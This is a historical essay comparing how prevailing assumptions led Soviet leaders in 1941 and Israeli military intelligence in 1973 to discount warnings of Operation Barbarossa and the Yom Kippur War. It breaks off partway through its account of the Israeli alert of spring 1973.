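# Operation Barbarossa and the 1973 Yom Kippur War: how a prevailing conception defeated the warnings

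## The two surprise attacks and the idea of a conception

Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, began on 22 June 1941 and opened the eastern front of the Second World War. The Yom Kippur War, between Israel and a coalition led by Egypt and Syria, began on 6 October 1973 with a joint attack on territory that Israel had held since 1967. Both attacks surprised governments whose intelligence services had already collected considerable evidence of them. The best-known explanation, at least for 1973, is that the defenders had a theory of what the enemy would do and interpreted the evidence in light of it. Israelis call such a theory a *konceptzia*, or conception, and have used the word as a criticism since the war.

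### The German invasion of 1941

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and secretly divided eastern Europe between them. On 31 July 1940, Adolf Hitler told a few of his generals that he had decided to invade the Soviet Union. Germany assigned about 3.05 million men in 148 divisions to the attack, with 3,350 tanks and 2,770 aircraft, according to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, the opening chapter of a US Army history of the campaign. Three army groups drove towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, and Romanian and Finnish forces joined them. The Soviet Union had about 2.9 million men in its western districts and far more tanks than the Germans, though many were obsolete.

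The first reports of the bombing reached the Soviet defence ministry at about four in the morning. The order to counterattack went out four hours later. By then the Germans held every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the Carpathians and were capturing Soviet soldiers in their barracks. An online history of the campaign, *The Period 22nd June to 5th August 1941*, puts Soviet aircraft losses by midnight at 1,811, of which 1,489 were destroyed on the ground.

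The American military historian David Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, describes how the Germans encircled the bulk of three Soviet armies west of Minsk in the first weeks. The Red Army, 5.5 million strong in June, lost at least 2.8 million men by 1 October and another 1.6 million by the end of the year. Surprise was only one cause of these losses. Stalin had purged the officer corps in the late 1930s, radios were scarce, and many divisions were short of men and trucks. The effect of surprise is clearest on the first day, when the Germans destroyed parked aircraft and captured bridges intact.

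The Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941 and eventually took Berlin, and the war in Europe ended on 9 May 1945. Glantz estimates that about 14.7 million Soviet military personnel died, well above what the official count of roughly 10 million killed, missing and captured implies. Germany lost the war on the eastern front, where the National WWII Museum's *Operation Barbarossa* (2021) places about four million of the five million German military dead.

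### The Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973

Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Both countries wanted the land back. They opened fire across the two ceasefire lines at once shortly before 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

Israel's defences were thin. A Jerusalem Post account puts the Egyptian force along the Suez Canal, which separated the two armies, at about 100,000 soldiers and 1,350 tanks. Israel had 450 soldiers in the Bar-Lev Line, its outposts along the canal, and 290 tanks in all of Sinai, only 90 of them near the water. On the Golan, Syria had eight tanks for every Israeli one. Egyptian infantry crossed the canal in hundreds of small boats, carrying portable anti-tank missiles, and held three bridgeheads by nightfall. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975)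 records that about half of the Israeli tanks in Sinai were out of action within 36 hours. Surprise was again only part of the problem, because Israeli commanders sent tanks against the waiting missile teams without infantry, a tactic that had succeeded in 1967.

Israel recovered faster than the Soviet Union had. It stopped the Syrians within about a day, had restored nearly all of the old line on the Golan by 10 October, and then advanced to about 30 kilometres from Damascus. After an Egyptian offensive failed on 14 October, Israeli forces crossed the canal themselves and threatened to cut off an Egyptian army. A final ceasefire took hold on 25 October. Between 2,500 and 2,800 Israelis and at least 8,000 people on the Arab side had died. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had fought more for a political effect than a military one, and he largely achieved it when Israel gave back the Sinai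 under the 1979 peace treaty.

### Who received the reports, and why time mattered

In the Soviet Union the evidence went to one man, Joseph Stalin, who had led the Communist Party for years and also became head of the government on 6 May 1941. The GRU, the army's intelligence arm, and the NKGB, the state security service, collected most of the foreign intelligence he saw. Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the General Staff, later recalled that Stalin was convinced Germany would strike first for the Ukraine, and wrote that "it never occurred to anybody to question the correctness of his opinion." Zhukov was writing after Stalin's death and had reason to shift the blame to him. According to a later Soviet staff study, the General Staff reached the same mistaken view on its own.

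In 1973 Israel's prime minister was Golda Meir, its defence minister was Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff was David Elazar. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents abroad, but Aman, the military intelligence branch under Major General Eli Zeira, was responsible for judging whether war was likely. Aman's Research Department produced the only national estimate, so the cabinet had no other estimate to compare it with.

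The cabinet had good reason to trust Aman. In *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a study for the US Army, George Gawrych (1996) counts intelligence as one of three pillars of the 1967 victory, along with the air force and the armoured corps. A year after that war, an Egyptian newspaper editor close to the government conceded that intelligence had been important to Israel's success. Israeli pilots had struck between 8:30 and 9:00 a.m., when they knew Egyptian air defences were exposed, and while Egypt's top commander was flying to inspect his troops.

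Israel also needed Aman to be right, because a country of just over three million people could not afford a large standing army. Most of its soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs, and business suffered whenever the government called them up, according to a history of the war published by Macmillan. Calling them up at every rumour would have been ruinous. The Arab states had larger populations and could keep big armies permanently in the field. In Sinai this left one Israeli division facing five, with the reserves more than 250 kilometres away. The regulars and the air force were supposed to hold the line until the reserves arrived, but the reserves could arrive in time only if the government called them up early enough.

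The conquests of 1967 had made this harder, although most Israelis thought the opposite. Before 1967, an Egyptian army had to cross the Sinai desert to threaten Israel, and that movement gave warning. Afterwards, it could attack from roughly its normal positions. The CIA study lists Israel's failure to recognise this loss of early warning among the reasons it did not react to the mounting evidence.

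The Soviet problem was different, because about five million men were already under arms by June 1941 but were not in position to meet an attack. The units nearest the frontier were mostly in barracks up to 30 miles behind it, and the rearmost covering divisions were as much as 180 miles back. Soviet planners thought this tolerable because they expected a pause between the outbreak of war and the main battle. Soviet memoirs and studies put the expected pause at anything from several days to almost three weeks. An alert went out on the night of 21 June but failed to reach all the field commands before the Germans attacked. To be ready, Moscow needed to foresee how the war would start as well as that it was coming.

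### Some terms

A conception is a settled theory of what an adversary (or a system) will do that people use to interpret new reports. "The conception" refers to the theory Aman held in 1973. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* describes it as the belief that Egypt would attack only when it had the air power to take on the Israeli Air Force, and that Syria would attack only if Egypt did.

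Conceptions rest on strategic assumptions, which are general beliefs about an opponent's aims and the conditions under which it would attack. One such assumption was Stalin's belief that Germany would want Ukraine's farmland and resources first. Tactical indicators are observable signs of preparation, such as the crossing equipment that Egypt massed along the canal in the days before the 1973 war.

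A signal is a report that truly points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading material around it. In March 1941 the US under secretary of state, Sumner Welles, told the Soviet ambassador that Washington had authentic information about a German plan to attack; that was a signal. The exercises that the Egyptian army held near the canal between May and August 1973 were noise. (This sorting is easy now. Beforehand, a signal and a piece of noise can look exactly alike.)

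A warning is an assessment clear and early enough to make leaders act before an attack. Accurate reports alone do not amount to one. A day and a half before the 1973 war, the cabinet had many indicators of an attack but no warning from Aman, which was responsible for giving one and still rated the probability of war as low.

### How "konceptzia" became a term of blame

The word was neutral at first. The Israeli defence columnist Amir Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, traces it to the East European languages of Israel's founders and gives its literal meaning as "an interrelated set of working assumptions on a specific topic," which any planning staff has. By Oren's account, Israelis first used it as a criticism in 1972, when they applied it to the faulty security plan at the Munich Olympics, where Palestinian gunmen killed eleven members of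 the Israeli team. The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry set up in November 1973, then applied it to Aman's thinking in a report that also recommended Zeira's dismissal. Oren writes that Israelis have not dared to embrace the term since.

A related Hebrew word, *mekhdal*, means roughly a culpable failure to act, and it became the standard term for the unreadiness of 1973. *Translatable but Debatable*, Elephant's column on Hebrew words that resist translation, quotes the military historian Martin van Creveld on words derived from it. A *mechdalnik* was an officer who shared in the disgrace, and a *mechdalit* was the kind of car that officers drove.

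*Mekhdal* implies that people were at fault for what they failed to do, while *konceptzia* implies that they were at fault for what they thought. In 1973 intelligence officers were responsible for assessing Egyptian intentions, so the second word places the blame on them. Oren believes that the commission emphasized *konceptzia* to spare the politicians. He is a party to that dispute, but the commission did decline to rule on Dayan's responsibility.

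Accounts also differ on what the conception was. *The fog of certainty* (2017), an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, defines it broadly as the belief that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. In Oren's narrower version, Sadat would not attack until he had a weapon that could reach Israeli cities and so deter Israel from bombing Egypt's. According to Oren, this was real Egyptian thinking, which Israel had learned through a highly placed agent, Ashraf Marwan. The two versions imply different mistakes by Aman. If the narrow version is right, Aman held a theory that had once been true and failed to notice that it no longer was. The broad version was wrong from the start, because it misjudged what Sadat would count as winning. He needed only to hold some ground for a few days, long enough for the superpowers to step in and force negotiations.

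### Why some theory is unavoidable

Analysts cannot do without conceptions and look only at the facts. Long before the war, Egypt had built a row of earth mounds overlooking the Israeli side of the canal. Anyone there could see them, and the accepted view was that they were observation posts. On 6 October, Egyptian tanks and missile teams appeared on top of them and fired across the water. Even a sharp photograph of a mound could not have settled its purpose in advance, because interpreting it required an idea of what Egypt wanted it for.

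Historians also interpret the same evidence differently, even though they have far more time. In 1941 the Soviet frontier armies stood in three echelons, a layout suited to an offensive. Some writers have taken this as evidence that Stalin meant to attack Germany, whereas *The World Will Hold Its Breath* treats it as ordinary Soviet doctrine for answering an invasion.

According to the Brookings essay, assumptions fill the gaps in information, and those gaps are widest around leaders' intentions. The essay also says that the usual response to a report that does not fit the assessment is to explain the report in a way that leaves the assessment intact. This habit often gives the right answer, because most military exercises are not cover for an attack, though it looks damning after a disaster.

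Holding a theory also does not always lead to failure. Before the 1967 war, Aman's chief, Aharon Yariv, believed that Egypt would not fight Israel while its army was tied up in Yemen's civil war. According to the same essay, he dropped that belief within days when the deployment of the Egyptian air force was evidence against it. Having a conception therefore cannot fully explain the failure in 1941 or 1973, and there are four rival accounts of what else went wrong.

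One explanation is that the theory caused the failure because Stalin and Aman's analysts were so sure of it that they interpreted each new report to fit. Another is that the evidence was ambiguous and the attackers worked hard to mislead, so a careful reader with no fixed theory might also have misjudged it. A third blames the intelligence chiefs, who decided which reports their leaders saw and how much doubt came with them. The last is that the leaders understood the danger and chose to run the risk. Mordechai Gazit, a senior official under Meir whom the Washington Institute quotes, thought "complete trust" in the standing army, not the *konceptzia*, kept Dayan and Elazar from calling up the reserves.

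## What Moscow knew in 1941 and how Stalin read it

In the Soviet case, all four explanations depend on what Stalin believed, and the evidence for that is indirect. Historians infer his beliefs from his orders, his notes on reports and the memoirs of men who worked for him, many of whom had reputations to protect. In a review of *What Stalin Knew*, a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, Steury (2006) doubts that historians can ever settle the matter. Historians do agree fairly well on the outline.

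### Stalin's beliefs

Stalin did not expect peace with Germany to last. According to *When Stalin Faced Hitler*, Anixneuseis' reprint of a 2017 essay by Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin, the question for him was whether war could be avoided in 1941. Several beliefs made him think he could get through the summer, after which the approach of winter would rule out an invasion until 1942.

One of Stalin's assumptions was that Germany would not attack in the east before it had beaten Britain. Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and he thought its leaders had learned from this. The analogy was weaker than it looked, because Britain had no army on the Continent in 1941. Hitler also saw Britain's survival as a reason to attack the Soviet Union. He lacked the ships and aircraft to defeat Britain, but his army could attack in the east, and he thought the British were holding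 out in the hope of Soviet help. In his invasion order of 18 December 1940, which Spartacus Educational's *Red Orchestra* quotes from a Soviet agent's memoir, he told the armed forces to be ready to defeat the Soviet Union "before the end of the war against Great Britain."

Stalin also believed that Germany needed Soviet supplies too badly to put them at risk. The Soviet Union was shipping grain and oil to Germany in exchange for machine tools and weapons, and he knew that German shortages were severe. Senior German diplomats reasoned similarly. On 28 April 1941 the ambassador to Moscow, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, told Hitler that the Soviet Union could deliver up to five million tons of grain the following year, according to captured papers in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*. The same day Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary at the German Foreign Office, wrote that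 Germany would defeat Russia militarily but lose by it economically. Stalin's argument was reasonable, but Hitler resented depending on Moscow, and conquest was a way to end the dependence.

Stalin read the German build-up on the border as blackmail. He expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum, probably demanding Ukraine, the oil fields of the Caucasus and the right to march across Soviet territory towards the British in the Near East and India. Stalin would then give way if the terms were tolerable or, more likely, drag out the talks until it was too late in the year to invade. German deception encouraged this belief. It was hard to dislodge because a bluff and a real attack would both begin with a large build-up, so each new division on the border fitted what Stalin already expected.

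Stalin also thought that Britain wanted to provoke a Soviet-German war. Britain stood to gain from one, and Kotkin thinks Stalin was right about the motive. Decades later, his former foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was still asking in an interview how anyone could have trusted Churchill on the subject (quoted at length in Hill, 2010, *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*). But that motive gave Britain as much reason to pass on a true warning as to invent a false one.

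Finally, Stalin believed he would have time even if he was wrong about everything else. Like his planners, he expected a pause of two weeks or more before the main battle. In memoirs quoted by the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Zhukov concedes that neither he nor the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, expected massed German armour on every main line of advance on the first day. Yet in mid-May the two men had drafted a plan for a pre-emptive strike, which noted that the German army was already fully mobilised and could attack by surprise before the Red Army deployed. This was correct, but Soviet planning for the first days of a war still did not reflect it when Germany invaded five weeks later.

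### The warnings up to April

The earliest warnings concerned Hitler's decision to attack and contained little about timing. Leopold Trepper, who ran a Soviet spy network in western Europe, later made the doubtful claim that Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo, immediately forwarded a copy of the December invasion order to Moscow. Sorge worked under cover as a German journalist and depended on what the German ambassador and military attaché told him. Hill finds that before May he had neither a date nor evidence that Germany was firmly committed to an attack. The news site Global Village Space reports that on 5 March Sorge sent a microfilmed German telegram that put the attack in mid-June, which is hard to reconcile with Hill's finding.

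The best sources were in Berlin. The NKGB had one agent at air force headquarters, code-named Starshina ("sergeant major"), and another in the economics ministry, code-named Korsikanets ("the Corsican"). Korsikanets reported at the beginning of April that Germany had firmly decided to attack, and Starshina confirmed it by the end of the month. Both men could describe preparations inside their own offices in detail, but neither had a firm date, and they supplied no German documents to support their reports. Kotkin notes that even on the last day before the invasion, nearly all the intelligence on Stalin's desk was hearsay. Such material was easy to call disinformation, as Filipp Golikov, the head of the GRU, had done in March with reports of a war that spring.

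Churchill's message had better evidence behind it, but Stalin had more reason to distrust the sender, who in his view most wanted him to fight Germany. British codebreakers had followed German armoured divisions moving back and forth between Romania and southern Poland during the crisis in Yugoslavia, which suggested that Germany wanted them near the Soviet border. Churchill sent this information to his ambassador in Moscow, Stafford Cripps, on 3 April. It reached Molotov's deputy, and through him Stalin, a little over a fortnight later. By then the news was old, and Stalin still had to work out for himself what the movements implied.

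Diplomats in Moscow were meanwhile trading rumours. On 24 April the German naval attaché there told Berlin that the British ambassador was predicting war on 22 June and others were predicting 20 May. The attaché called the rumours "manifestly absurd" and was trying to counteract them, so he evidently did not know his own government's plans. The 20 May prediction did some harm, because Stalin grew more sceptical as each predicted date passed.

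German aircraft over Soviet territory were harder to dismiss as gossip. On 21 April the Soviet foreign ministry handed the German embassy a list of 80 violations of Soviet airspace in little more than three weeks. In one of them, on 15 April, a Soviet fighter forced down a twin-engined German plane near Rovno, in western Ukraine, and the crew blew it up. *The First Days of the War*, Khristoforov's Russian-language study of papers in the archive of the FSB, Russia's security service, reports that investigators recovered three high-altitude cameras, exposed film and 46 scraps of map from the wreck. The crew had photographed a railway station and the country around a town 90 kilometres from Kiev.

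The flights then became much more frequent. Lavrenty Beria, head of the secret police, reported on 12 June that 185 German planes had crossed the border since October, 91 of them since the start of May. Border posts logged 104 from German territory between 10 and 21 June. If both tallies counted planes the same way, the daily rate had roughly quadrupled.

A Soviet order from March 1940 forbade firing on German planes as long as they did not come often. Stalin kept to this policy even when they came constantly. According to *When Stalin Was Caught Napping* (Greenspan, 2016), the Germans' excuse was that inexperienced pilots were losing their way. Kotkin suggests that Stalin also tolerated the flights because he wanted the Germans to see how large the Red Army was. If so, he was relying on the flights to deter Germany while the German air force was using them to choose its targets.

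### From May to the middle of June

In May some warnings began to include dates. Sorge reported on the 15th that the invasion would start between 20 and 22 June, and on the 19th that Germany would concentrate nine armies and 150 divisions. This was nearly right, though at best second-hand, since his sources were Germans in Tokyo who had heard it from Germans in Berlin. Someone in Moscow apparently suspected that the report had confused armies with corps, which are much smaller. In a message of 17 June, reproduced in Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups*, the agent behind the nine-army report was still insisting that he had meant armies. Other agents remained vague. An informant in London described German preparations in a report that Russia's Presidential Library lists under 19 May, but could not say when the attack would come.

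A few warnings were odd enough to arouse suspicion by themselves. Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow, gave one to the Soviet government. Steury calls it "nothing short of bizarre", and a suspicious man would understandably look for a trick in it.

By the middle of June, ordinary people could see the signs at the frontier and in the ports. German sentries stopped saluting their Soviet counterparts. On 13 June the trade commissar told Stalin that Germany was refusing to send tankers to collect oil products from Batumi, according to the document list in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*. Two days later Polish women reportedly shouted across a border river in broken Russian that war would start in a week. The NKGB also discovered that German saboteurs entering Soviet territory had orders to report to the nearest German unit if the German army crossed the border before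 they got back. These orders were better evidence of a coming attack than another division on the border, because an army that was only bluffing would have had little reason to issue them.

Stalin's public answer was a statement by TASS, the Soviet news agency, which Moscow radio broadcast on 13 June and the newspapers printed the next day. According to *Moscow's Denial*, a press report from that week in Papers Past, TASS called the rumours of war absurd, blamed forces hostile to both countries, remarked that the talk had grown after Cripps arrived in London, and declared that Germany had presented no demands. The statement reflected Stalin's beliefs that the British were behind the rumours and that Germany would make demands before any attack. The sentence about demands may even have been an invitation to Hitler to make some, but he made none. Zhukov said the statement made the Soviet border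 troops dangerously complacent.

It also made bad news harder to deliver. On 16 June the NKGB's office in Berlin sent an urgent report from its source Starshina, and the next day Stalin summoned the state security commissar and his head of foreign intelligence, Pavel Fitin. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir he wrote in 1970, Fitin recalls that Stalin paced the room without offering them a seat. Stalin asked whether Germany was really planning to attack. They kept silent, because they had read in the newspapers three days earlier that Germany was honouring the pact. He then asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that he was a German who sympathised with communism, worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed. After a long pause, Stalin said the report was disinformation and dismissed them.

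Stalin's written comment on Starshina's intelligence was that the man was "not a 'source', but a disinformer". Hill dates the comment to 16 June, a day before Fitin remembered the meeting taking place. Fitin may also have remembered the report as more specific than it was. He has it naming 22 June as the day of the attack, whereas Kotkin quotes the reports from Berlin as stating that Germany had "completed all war preparations", a phrase that gives no date. Either way, the report came from an officer at the headquarters that was planning the air attack, and Stalin, at least in Fitin's account, gave no reason for rejecting it. Fitin left the meeting wondering whether his agent had made a mistake. He and the commissar cabled Berlin to have the report checked, but the war began before they had an answer.

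More reports giving dates arrived in the last days before the invasion. A GRU telegram from Sofia on 20 June mentioned a possible clash on the 21st or 22nd, and on the 21st the security police in Leningrad reported that a German firm was recalling its specialists by the 22nd, according to the Presidential Library. Molotov later defended the leadership by saying that the intelligence reports had contained everything except the date of the invasion. He was talking about his time as head of the government, which ended on 6 May, and his claim is roughly fair for that period, though plainly untrue of June.

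### The night of 21 June

In Kotkin's account, Stalin spent Saturday, the day before the invasion, in his Kremlin office with conflicting reports. His ambassador in London thought an attack unlikely, despite receiving information from British intercepts that suggested otherwise. His ambassador in Berlin had finally concluded that invasion was imminent, and Stalin remarked that the man was "not such a smart fellow." But Stalin was unsure enough to telephone the commander of the Moscow military district at about two in the afternoon and tell him to bring the capital's air defences to 75 per cent readiness.

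At seven that evening Gerhard Kegel, a Soviet spy in the German embassy, slipped out to meet his handler. He reported that German staff who lived elsewhere in the city had orders to move into the embassy at once, and that all of them thought war would come that night. Kegel was describing what he had just seen, but on whether war was coming he could only report what embassy staff believed. A courier brought the news to Stalin at eight. Within twenty minutes Stalin had dismissed most of the officials in the room without deciding anything important.

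Then Zhukov telephoned to report that a German soldier had crossed the frontier and was warning of an invasion within hours. Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* names one of that evening's deserters as Alfred Liskow, who swam the river Bug near the town of Sokal and told the border guards that the attack would begin at dawn. A front-line soldier could be expected to know his own unit's orders, but not whether the whole army had the same ones. Zhukov and Timoshenko reached the Kremlin at 8:50. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict, and Timoshenko replied that they thought the man was telling the truth.

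The two officers spent an hour and a half in Stalin's office, and Kotkin describes the discussion as relatively heated, although Zhukov later wrote that Stalin "immediately agreed" to put the troops on alert. Meanwhile, a few hours before the invasion, Stalin was still trying to find out what Hitler's demands were. Molotov called in Schulenburg, the German ambassador, and asked him why Germany was dissatisfied with the Soviet Union. Schulenburg said that Berlin had told him nothing.

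The officers left at 10:20 with Directive No. 1, which warned the frontier commands of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June. Troops were to occupy their firing positions secretly during the night, and air units were to disperse and camouflage their planes before dawn. Commanders were to avoid any "provocative action" and take no further measures without specific instructions. These are the terms of an alert, although Kotkin calls the directive an order for full-scale mobilisation. Hill points out that full mobilisation came only after the Germans had attacked. Most of the intended recipients at the front never got the directive.

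In the Baltic district, fear of provocation kept aircraft on the ground even after an order to take off had arrived. At about three in the morning the district's air force received orders to fly combat missions. Half an hour later the district commander cancelled them because he suspected the Germans were trying to provoke an incident. German bombers then caught the planes on their airfields, and the district lost 133 aircraft that day. Khristoforov found this account in the criminal case file of the district's air commander, who had good reason to blame his superior.

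### How many warnings there were

Writers often cite the number of warnings Stalin ignored. Steury gives 87 "separate, credible intelligence warnings" "by one count", but does not say whose. Defense Media Network repeats the figure with the same qualification and no source, and Gateway to Russia gives "over 80". These figures probably come from Barton Whaley's book *Codeword Barbarossa*, which listed 84 separate warning reports, according to a review of the same title by Stine (1974).

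The difference of three matters less than the change in what is being counted. Whaley listed reports that he thought had reached Soviet intelligence, while Steury describes them as credible warnings that Stalin received. Whaley had little access to Soviet files in 1973, so he could seldom have known which reports reached Stalin. His list also counts reports rather than independent sources, so one agent who reported often can account for many entries. Greenspan counts something else, writing that Soviet intelligence "purportedly" gave the right date, or nearly the right one, 47 times in the last ten days before the invasion.

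Some of the reports that historians treat as warnings may not have been warnings, a complaint Steury makes about Murphy's book. German troop movements in July 1940 did not necessarily have anything to do with an attack on the Soviet Union, and neither did Hitler's trip to the Baltic coast in May 1941, when he visited two battleships. These totals also leave out the reports that pointed the other way. The historian Kirill Anderson, interviewed in Anderson's *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, describes Stalin receiving predictions of a June attack along with military intelligence reports that called such predictions a British provocation. The figure of 84 is useful evidence that there was a great deal of warning material, but not of how strong the case looked to someone reading all the reports.

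### Counting German divisions

The GRU's estimates of German strength on the border are a better test of what Moscow knew, because historians can compare them at least roughly with the real figure.

| Date (1941) | Who made the estimate | Divisions facing the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start of March | GRU | 70 |
| 5 May | GRU | 103–107 |
| 19 May | Sorge | 150 |
| June | GRU | 120–122 |
| 22 June, in hindsight | US Army history | 148 |
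| 22 June, in hindsight | Kotkin | about 200 |

The two later totals differ partly because 148 counts only the German divisions assigned to the attack, while Kotkin's 200 seems to include Germany's allies. The GRU's last estimate was less than a fifth below the first total and about two-fifths below the second. Either way, Moscow knew that a very large and quickly growing army was on its border. In March and April alone, the number of German tank divisions there had doubled from six to twelve.

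The estimate was more misleading about the rest of the German army. The GRU believed that Germany had 285 divisions and that 122 to 126 of them faced Britain, slightly more than faced the Soviet Union. Anyone who already thought Hitler would deal with Britain first could conclude from those figures that Germany had not yet turned east.

### What Stalin did about it

Stalin did respond to the build-up, slowly and in secret. In late April and early May he approved the transfer of troops to the west from the Trans-Baikal region and the Far East, with smaller numbers from the Urals and Siberia. On 25 May the 16th Army received orders to leave Trans-Baikal, and the first trains departed the next day, according to Military Review's *1941. Where was the 16th Army preparing to redeploy?*. In early June the army used large "wargames" as a pretext to bring under-strength divisions closer to their full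 numbers. But the Soviet mobilisation plan required 6.5 million men in the western part of the country, and by 22 June fewer than half were there.

Stalin would not let these forces take up combat positions, and he kept Soviet planes at least six miles from the border. He was worried about the German generals as well as Hitler, because he thought some of them wanted war and would use any incident to push Hitler into it. His measures make sense if he wanted to be ready in 1942 or later and thought that looking ready in 1941 would provoke the attack.

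Stalin also tried to frighten the Germans off. He let German visitors tour Soviet aircraft and tank factories, and his spies spread rumours that Soviet bombers would answer an invasion by dropping chemical and biological agents on Berlin. The Red Army had about 25,000 tanks, and Kotkin comments that Stalin would have been deterred in Hitler's place.

Hitler, for his part, mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was far weaker than this. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Carl Gustav Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said a country could start a war with 35,000 tanks. By then, he said, the Germans had destroyed more than 34,000. Steury judges that Stalin's intelligence services had served him well and Hitler's had served him badly. Stalin was therefore predicting the behaviour of a man who did not know what Stalin knew about the Red Army. Better information might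 not have prevented the invasion, though. Hitler told Mannerheim that it would have made the choice harder, but that he "would have taken the decision to invade anyhow."

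## What Israeli intelligence knew in 1973 and how it read it

Aman's thinking in 1973 is easier to follow than Stalin's in 1941 because Aman wrote it down. Its Research Department sent out digests of incoming reports, usually with its own interpretation. Uri Bar-Joseph's *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* compares those digests with what Egypt and Syria were actually doing. Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, wrote the study in 1998 during about 40 days of reserve duty with Aman's researchers, and the army published it in 2023.

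For the raw reports, Bar-Joseph relied on a collection compiled by Yoel Ben-Porat, the head of Aman's signals unit in 1973. Bar-Joseph warns that almost all the reports in it point to war, whereas analysts at the time saw them mixed in with everything else. He doubts that the analysts had much good evidence against war, because their own digests cite hardly any. Still, the evidence that war was coming probably looked less clear to them than it does in his study.

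### The conception and its source

The Agranat Commission (1974) reported that, under the conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and in particular to attack the main airfields and paralyse the Israeli Air Force. The conception also held that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

In Bar-Joseph's more detailed version, Aman accepted that Egypt badly wanted Sinai back, and that Sadat had decided he would have to use force, if only to get diplomacy moving. It also accepted that the Egyptian army could cross the canal at any time with the troops it always kept there. According to the theory, fear of the Israeli Air Force held Egypt back. Aman estimated that Egypt needed five squadrons of long-range fighter-bombers to overcome this fear and would not have them before 1975.

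The theory was precise enough to test, but it made most military evidence irrelevant. Aman already accepted that Egypt could always cross the canal, so guns and bridges there only confirmed what it believed. Its estimate therefore depended almost entirely on its reading of Sadat's intentions.

The most highly placed of the secret sources behind this theory was Ashraf Marwan, a Mossad spy who was a close aide to Sadat and the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Some Israelis later argued that he was a double agent, which Bar-Joseph rejects in *A Question of Loyalty*. A CIA review of a book about Marwan credits him with cementing the conception. He gave Israel Egyptian plans under which the army would not try to retake Sinai until it had neutralised Israel's command of the air. Zeira and the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, limited his reports to Meir's inner circle,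 while analysts received the contents sorted by subject, without the source's identity.

### Sadat's decision of October 1972

On 24 October 1972 Sadat met his senior commanders at his house in Giza for three hours and told them that Egypt would go to war with the weapons it had. The war minister, Ahmed Sadek, and some of the others doubted that such a war could succeed. Sadat replied that he was not asking for their opinion. Two days later he replaced Sadek with Ahmed Ismail and removed the deputy minister and the commander of the navy, who had both expressed reservations.

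Sadat could do without the bombers because he was planning a smaller war that did not require Egypt to destroy Israeli airfields. Egyptian troops, protected by anti-aircraft missiles, would take a strip along the east bank of the canal and try to hold it. In a directive to Ismail on 1 October 1973, Sadat set the aims of inflicting the heaviest possible losses and convincing Israel that occupying Egyptian land was not worthwhile. Bar-Joseph treats the Giza meeting as the point at which the conception stopped being valid.

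Israel heard within weeks that Sadat was thinking of war. In November, Mossad sources reported that he had ordered the army to open fire at the end of December and to prepare for something bigger afterwards, although it was not certain that he would go through with it. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meeting Meir called on 1 December to discuss these reports. Zeira thought the chance of an attempt to cross the canal was "close to zero". Dayan expected Egypt to resume fighting early in 1973, but only with local shooting. Zamir was warier than Zeira but also expected at most a small war. Two days later Meir told the cabinet that war "isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat then put off the plan, and no fighting broke out along the canal.

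Much better information arrived in January 1973. Aman received reports on the Giza meeting that covered Sadat's order, the argument that followed and the reason for Sadek's dismissal. It also learned that Ismail had ordered a plan for infantry divisions to cross the canal and armoured forces to break out after them, and that Egyptian troops had successfully practised breaching the earth rampart on the Israeli side. The reports were not all consistent. In one version Egypt intended only raids and air strikes, beginning in May, and some Egyptian officers did not believe Sadat meant to fight at all.

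On 24 January the Egyptian branch of the Research Department dismissed the central report. The analysts wrote that it did not show that Sadat had decided to open fire in the coming months, let alone that he had an operational plan. They suggested that such reports reflected wishful thinking in Cairo, or that Egypt wanted to frighten foreign governments into pressing for a settlement. They considered the training routine.

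Aman's general estimate was also becoming less accurate. In mid-1972 Aman had recognised that Egypt was seeking "a military option, even if a limited one." By February 1973 it rated even sporadic fighting as unlikely and expected that Sadat, if he had to choose, would put off the struggle over Sinai for a long time and spend less on the army. The estimate probably changed partly because in July 1972 Sadat had expelled the Soviet forces stationed in Egypt, which made the country look weaker.

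According to Bar-Joseph, at least some of the new information came from the same source as the conception. The CIA review likewise says that Marwan reported the change accurately and that Aman's officers refused to believe him. Since his earlier reports had been trusted as support for the conception, there was presumably as much reason to trust the new ones that contradicted it. But an analyst who received his reports in unattributed pieces may not have known that both came from the same man.

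### The alert of April and May 1973

Early in 1973, the Egyptian head of operations, Mohamed el-Gamasy, identified three suitable periods for an attack: May, August, and September to October. In mid-April, two sources told Israel that Egypt meant to open fire, probably within a month. A source with good access then gave the date as 19 May or 16 June, and in the second week of May another source also gave 19 May. Israel also received the war plan, in which five Egyptian infantry divisions would cross the canal on a broad front after a 38-minute bombardment, while three Syrian divisions attacked on the Golan. Egypt and Syria attacked in October with essentially the same plan.

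The physical signs were less clear. In early April, air photographs showed more artillery near the canal than Israel had ever seen there, and at the start of May Egypt called up reservists. But on 9 May the divisions normally based around Cairo were still there, and Syria had dismantled part of its emergency deployment in late April.

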